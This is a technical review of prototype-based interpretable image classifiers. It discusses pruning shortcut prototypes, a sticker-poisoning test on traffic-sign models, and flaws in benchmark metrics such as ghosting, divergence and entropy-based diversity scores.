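Chen and colleagues automatically prune background prototypes from ProtoPNet. They look at the training patches nearest to each prototype and remove the prototype if the patches come from many different classes, because it then usually represents background. This shortens the explanation and loses little evidence, since foliage that appears with every species does little to distinguish them. But the rule would miss the horse watermark, which works as a shortcut. If only horse photographs carry the watermark, the nearest patches all come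 from one class, as they do for a good prototype.

Gautam and colleagues tested manual pruning on photographs of traffic signs. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to stop signs in the training data, trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class, and removed the prototypes whose heat maps seemed to highlight the sticker. Then they retrained the last layer. In a third version, they added the sticker to 15% of the stop signs and labelled those as speed-limit signs, as an attacker might. The table shows how many stop signs the model classified correctly.

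| Training data | Test signs | All prototypes | Suspects removed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on every stop sign | With sticker | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| | Without | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Sticker on half | With sticker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Without | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Sticker on 15%, labelled as speed limits | With sticker | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| | Without | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

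In the first version, removing two of the ten prototypes seemed to work, but retraining brought the accuracy on signs with stickers back to 88.8%, so the other eight must also have carried information about the sticker. Pruning improved the explanation far more than the model. A user would see eight prototypes that appear unrelated to the sticker, but the model still recognises only 38.2% of clean stop signs.

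The second version shows that the heat maps had also picked out the wrong prototypes, since removing them did not change the results for signs with stickers. According to PRP, all ten prototypes responded to the sticker to some degree, and two others reacted strongly even to random noise. Those two contradict the claim that prototypes stand for something, much as ghosted prototypes contradict the claim that the model uses its prototypes.

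Gautam and colleagues therefore propose cleaning the data instead of the model. For every training image, they compute one PRP map per prototype, ten in all. They then sort the images into two groups using clustering methods that treat the maps as different views of the same image. Two of the five methods they tried separated images with stickers from those without at least 94.5% of the time in every setting: stickers on half of the stop signs, stickers on a fifth of them, and the attack. The user can then remove the affected images and retrain the model. This works only if enough clean images remain, so it would not help when every stop sign has a sticker.

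ProtoPDebug, another method that Elhadri and colleagues describe, retrains the model using human feedback. Users mark prototypes that represent a shortcut, and an added loss term keeps the model from learning them again. Mistaken or malicious feedback can make the model worse. Even careful users can mark only what the heat map shows them, so if it highlights the pole below the sign instead of the sticker, they will mark the pole.

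## Testing transparency, diversity and trustworthiness on the same encoder

Most designers of prototype-based models have compared their design with older ones using an encoder, datasets and measures they chose themselves. A fairer comparison needs agreed requirements and a common set-up. Gautam and colleagues proposed the requirements in the 2022 ProtoVAE paper and tried to provide the common set-up a year later.

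### The three requirements

Gautam and colleagues require a model to be transparent, diverse and trustworthy. As before, a transparent model bases its predictions on prototypes that people can view. A diverse model has prototypes that do not overlap in the embedding space. A trustworthy model is as accurate as its black-box counterpart, gives similar explanations for similar images, and explains what each input feature actually contributed to the prediction.

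Transparency concerns the prototypes, the similarity function, the classifier and, where there is one, the decoder. Diversity concerns only where the prototypes lie. Trustworthiness depends on every part of the model, but mostly on the encoder, which largely determines the accuracy and is the only link between the similarities and the pixels.

The ProtoVAE paper also rates six designs against this list, and only ProtoVAE meets all three requirements. Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile with measurements. The paper rates SENN as trustworthy, although in its own tests SENN was less accurate than its black-box counterpart on all five datasets, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10. It rates FLINT as diverse, but FLINT came last on diversity when the same group measured it in 2023.

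### Four models and seven datasets

For the 2023 comparison, Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, FLINT, ProtoVAE and KMEx with five prototypes per class, or 20 for the faces in CelebA. The intended encoder was a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet. ProtoPNet used prototypes of whole images instead of parts, and FLINT's predictions came from its interpreter.

ProtoVAE failed to converge on some datasets with an encoder as large as a ResNet34, so it kept its own small encoders on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10. The four models therefore share an encoder architecture only on STL-10, QuickDraw and CelebA. Even there the weights differ, because KMEx keeps the trained classifier's weights and the other three models train their own.

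The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| | Digits | Fashion-MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | QuickDraw | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet34 | 99.4 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 98.5 |
| FLINT | 99.2 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 97.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4 | 92.4 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| ProtoVAE | 99.4 | 92.7 | 93.8 | 83.0 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 98.6 |
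| KMEx | 99.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 86.6 | 98.3 |

KMEx performs close to the plain network on every dataset, while the jointly trained models do better on some datasets and worse on others. Their largest drops, 3.7 to 6.2 points, are on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. Gautam and colleagues describe FLINT as significantly worse than the plain network on every dataset, but it was 0.8 points better on QuickDraw.

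### Ghosting

A prototype that is not the most similar one for any training image is a ghosted prototype. The ghosting score is the share of such prototypes:

1 − (prototypes that come first for at least one training image) / (all prototypes)

| | Digits | Fashion-MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | QuickDraw | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 61.0% | 58.0% | 49.0% | 16.5% | 22.1% | 15.6% | 69.5% |
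| ProtoVAE | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 64.2% | 56.1% | 33.5% |
| KMEx | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On handwritten digits, about 30 of ProtoPNet's 50 prototypes never ranked first for any image, a problem called ghosting. FLINT's results varied so much between runs that its averages mean little. On QuickDraw, for example, an average of 23% of its prototypes were ghosted, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points.

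ProtoVAE had the same kinds of geometric constraint on all seven datasets, but it ghosted a third to two thirds of its prototypes on the three where it used the ResNet34, and few on the other four. Gautam and colleagues suggest that such constraints protect a model from ghosting. The low figures on those four datasets may instead come from the small encoders or from the datasets themselves.

They also say that a model never uses its ghosted prototypes for prediction. This holds for KMEx, where only the nearest prototype counts, but the other three models add up weighted scores from all their prototypes. In the worked example with handwritten 7s and 1s, the 7 with a serif was not the nearest prototype for the sloppy digit, but the model would have predicted a 1 without it. So a prototype that is never the nearest can still change predictions. To find out whether a model needs its ghosted prototypes,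 one would have to delete them and count how many predictions change.

Ghosting is better evidence of whether a prototype represents the data. If a prototype is not the best match for any training image, it probably lies in a sparse region, and a user who sees its picture may mistake it for a common pattern. The score is lenient, though, because a prototype passes if it is the best match for just one image out of 60,000. KMEx was very unlikely to fail this test with five prototypes per class, because each of its prototypes is the centre of a group of training images. But its score got worse on STL-10 when Gautam and colleagues gave it more prototypes.

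### Agreement with the black-box counterpart

The table shows the remaining three measures for two datasets. They concern the pixels a prediction depends on and the similarities among prototypes. Lower is better for divergence and diversity, and higher is better for robustness.

| | Divergence, digits | Divergence, QuickDraw | Robustness, digits | Robustness, QuickDraw | Diversity, digits | Diversity, QuickDraw |
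|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet34 | | | 0.397 | 0.688 | | |
| FLINT | 0.696 | 0.783 | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.991 | 0.968 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.749 | 0.898 | 0.572 | 0.667 | 0.172 | 0.241 |
| ProtoVAE | 0.656 | 0.716 | 0.200 | 0.129 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| KMEx | 0.130 | 0.088 | 0.401 | 0.686 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The divergence compares two relevance maps of the same image, one from the self-explainable model and one from its black-box counterpart. Both come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a class probability back to the pixels in much the same way as PRP traces a similarity score. For each pixel, Gautam and colleagues take the largest absolute relevance among the colour channels and divide it by the total for the image, so that the values in each map add up to 1. If m_i and b_i are the shares of pixel i in the two maps, the divergence is

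Σ_i m_i · log(m_i / b_i)

which is 0 only if the maps are identical. For an image with two pixels and the shares (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.19. Because of the absolute values, a pixel that counts against the predicted class looks the same as one that counts for it.

KMEx has by far the lowest divergence, but it shares the black box's encoder, so nearly all of the calculation behind the two maps is identical. Some divergence is normal for the other three models, because two ordinary ResNet34s trained from different random starting points would also produce different maps. Without a measurement of how much two such ResNet34s diverge, it is unclear whether ProtoPNet's 0.749 is large.

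Gautam and colleagues attribute ProtoVAE's divergence to its variational autoencoder, which differs a lot from the black box. Architecture is unlikely to be the main reason, because ProtoPNet uses an ordinary ResNet34 and diverged more on both datasets in the table.

The measure also replaces part of the original 2022 requirement, which was that a trustworthy explanation show what actually contributed to the model's own prediction. A model that had learned to ignore a photographer's watermark, and showed this correctly, would diverge from a black box that relied on the watermark. Low divergence is useful for replacing a classifier without changing its behaviour, which is the purpose of KMEx, but it is not evidence that either model's explanations are true.

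### Robustness of the explanations

For the robustness score, Gautam and colleagues ranked the pixels of an image by relevance and replaced them with white noise, starting with the least relevant. They plotted the probability of the predicted class as pixels were replaced and took the area under that curve, averaged over 100 test images. If the relevance map ranks the important pixels highest, the probability should stay high until many pixels have been replaced.

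This procedure tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are enough to preserve the prediction. That comes closer to the requirement that explanations reflect real contributions than to the 2022 paper's definition of robustness, which involves comparing the explanations of two similar images. The score also depends on how the model reacts to noise in general, so Gautam and colleagues plotted a second curve for each model, with the pixels in random order. On digits, ProtoVAE's curve fell below its random curve, so its maps ranked the pixels worse than a random order did.

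No model scored best on every dataset. ProtoPNet had the best score on digits and ProtoVAE the best on CelebA (0.832), while KMEx mostly scored close to the plain ResNet34. The similarity function accounts for some of the differences. When Gautam and colleagues tried several in KMEx, unbounded ones, such as the negative distance and the dot product, gave the best robustness, while those that level off for distant prototypes did worse.

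In 2023, ProtoPNet scored far higher than ProtoVAE on digits and QuickDraw. The 2022 paper had reported the opposite order. In that test, Gautam and colleagues started from a random image and added the most relevant pixels first. ProtoVAE did better than ProtoPNet on digits, QuickDraw and house numbers, and ProtoPNet did worse than random on digits.

The direction of the test cannot explain the reversal, because both tests go through the same images in opposite order, apart from the exact kind of noise. Removing the 70% least relevant pixels from an image gives the same result as adding the 30% most relevant pixels to a random image. More likely causes are ProtoPNet's new encoder and image-level prototypes, and the two papers' different rules for tracing relevance through the layers.

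### An entropy score for diversity

The diversity score measures how distinct the prototypes are from one another. For each prototype, Gautam and colleagues use the model's similarity function to compute its similarity to all prototypes, including itself. A softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by the logarithm of the number of prototypes and averaged over all prototypes. It is 0 if every prototype is similar only to itself and 1 if all prototypes are equally similar, so a lower score means more diversity.

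They used each model's own similarity function to avoid favouring either distances or dot products. But a softmax depends on the size of its inputs. Suppose KMEx has 50 prototypes, each 10 away from every other. With the negative distance as similarity, each prototype has a similarity of 0 to itself and −10 to the others, and the score is 0.006. If every vector in the embedding space shrinks to a tenth of its length, the distances become 1 and the score rises to 0.995. Every image keeps the same nearest prototype, so no prediction changes, yet by this score the model goes from almost perfectly diverse to almost completely collapsed.

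Dot products have the same problem. If fifty prototypes have length 1 and are all at right angles, each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. The gap is again 1, so the score is still 0.995, although TesNet's designers regard this arrangement as ideal. FLINT's scores of 0.95 to 1.00 could therefore mean that its prototypes overlap, or only that its dot products are small.

ProtoVAE's similarity formula has the opposite effect on the score. If ε is 0.0001, a prototype's similarity to itself is 9.21, while its similarity to a distant prototype is close to 0. The lowest possible score with 50 prototypes is then 0.013. ProtoVAE scored 0.014 on all six datasets where it had 50 prototypes, including STL-10, where it ghosted 64% of them. Prototypes scattered through empty regions are far from one another, so they count as diverse.

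In the 2023 paper, Gautam and colleagues also kept ProtoPNet's trained encoder for digits and replaced its prototypes with k-means centres. The new prototypes looked much more varied, especially for the digits 1, 4, 5 and 7, but the score got worse, from 0.172 to 0.335. They caution that the score is useful only as an internal check on each model, and that their measures do not replace looking at the prototypes. The CelebA test, which counted how many labelled attributes the prototypes captured, is better suited to comparing models because it doesn't use the models' similarity functions.

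### Why reported accuracies clash

ProtoPNet's accuracy varies widely between papers, even on the same dataset. The table compares it with the black-box counterpart in each test.

| Dataset and year | Encoder | What the prototypes match | ProtoPNet | Points below its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2022 | Four convolutional layers | Patches | 67.8% | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 | ResNet34 | Whole images | 84.9% | 0.7 |
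| STL-10, 2023 | ResNet34 | Whole images | 88.1% | 3.7 |
| STL-10, 2026 | ResNet34 | Patches | 72.7% | 13.4 |
| Birds, 2019 | ResNet34 | Patches | 79.2% | at most 3.5 |
| Birds, 2026 | ResNet34 | Patches | 66.4% | 12.7 |

On CIFAR-10, ProtoPNet gained 17.1 points between the two papers while its black-box counterpart gained only 1.7, so a stronger encoder alone does not explain ProtoPNet's improvement. Projection, which ProtoVAE's designers had blamed, cannot be the whole explanation either, because the 2023 version still projects its prototypes and nearly matches the black-box network. That version also used a pretrained ResNet34 encoder and matched prototypes to whole images rather than patches. A patch from a small, blurry photograph may show too little to identify the object, but the two papers do not separate this effect from that of pretraining.

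The STL-10 results also suggest that patches are harder. In the 2026 rerun by Boubekki and Clemmensen, ProtoPNet classified 74.2% of its training images correctly, against 95.6% for the plain ResNet34, so it had failed to learn the task. Part of the fall in accuracy since 2023 is unrelated to prototypes, because the plain ResNet34 also dropped, from 91.8% to 86.1%.

On birds, the problem was overfitting. ProtoPNet classified 99.4% of the training photographs correctly but only 66.4% of the test photographs, so it had learned details that did not carry over to new images. In 2019, Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by cropping the photographs to the bird and adding altered copies to the training set. Boubekki and Clemmensen do not state whether they cropped theirs.

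Cropping probably accounts for only part of the 12.8-point difference. *ProtoMask* (2025) reports that leaving out cropping lowered accuracy for every model tested except ProtoPool, but in one comparison PIP-Net's accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 71.8%. Training may matter more, since the simpler scheme in the HyperPG experiments lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by about as much as the full difference. Comparing a new model with a figure copied from an old paper, or with a quick rerun, is therefore risky. For example, Carretero and colleagues list 79.2% for ProtoPNet without the spread between runs that they give for some of its other results, which suggests that the figure comes from the 2019 paper.

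### A second controlled comparison

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, each with its original part prototypes. All three used a pretrained ResNet50 with a 7 × 7 grid. The researchers tuned the training settings for each model and dataset, and reserved 30% of the images for the final test. They applied 22 measures, 13 of them new, to models trained on birds, cars, NICO (animal photographs) and AwA2. On AwA2, the models had to predict 49 visible attributes instead of a class. NICO was split so that the backgrounds differed between training and test images.

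The table gives accuracy and the average number of active prototypes per image. A prototype is active if its score is more than a tenth of the best match's score.

| | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars | Accuracy, NICO | Active, birds | Active, cars | Active, NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 1,348 | 1,198 | 16 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% | 1,262 | 1,080 | 16 |
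| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 89.9% | 168 | 170 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 91.4% | 68 | 69 | 71 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate model on all four datasets, and Schlinge and colleagues also consider it the most interpretable. They praise its consistently small number of active prototypes, but on NICO it had by far the most of any model. This number hardly changes between datasets, probably because PIP-Net's softmax assigns each of the 49 grid positions mainly to one prototype. It may therefore reflect the size of the grid more than the difficulty of the task.

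On birds and cars, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5% to 10% below the results in their original papers. Schlinge and colleagues think this is most likely because they cut the number of channels from 256 to 128 and corrected for unequal class sizes in only one of the loss terms. PIP-Net scored 8% lower, and they attribute this mainly to a change in its grid, which had 28 × 28 positions in the original. They did not test these explanations by changing one setting at a time. Each model still trained on about half of the bird photographs, as in the original studies, so a shortage of training data is not the cause. Their stricter separation of tuning and testing may explain some of the gap, if the original figures were slightly optimistic.

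Some of their measures avoid the scale problem of the entropy score. For example, to test whether prototypes differ, they measured how far apart an image's five best-matching prototypes peak on the grid. ProtoPNet's peaks were close together, while PIP-Net's were almost perfectly separated. PIP-Net also changed least when they altered the images' brightness, colour and sharpness. That result is as predictable as KMEx's low divergence, because PIP-Net's training includes a loss term for this kind of stability.

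Schlinge and colleagues checked whether each prototype matched the same labelled body part across the whole bird test set, and all the models did poorly. PIP-Net did slightly better than the others, but much worse than in its original paper, which covered only the ten best-matching patches of each prototype. A prototype can match a beak in its ten best patches and several other parts further down the list, where many of the images a user wants explained will fall.

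*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) introduces ProtoScore, a benchmark that averages the scores for several properties into one overall score. It assumes that prototypes should closely resemble training examples and together represent the dataset, so it excludes methods that deliberately place prototypes near the boundary between classes. The overall score makes models easy to rank, but a high score on one property can offset a low score on another. For example, ProtoPNet's robust maps would partly offset its many ghosted prototypes on digits.
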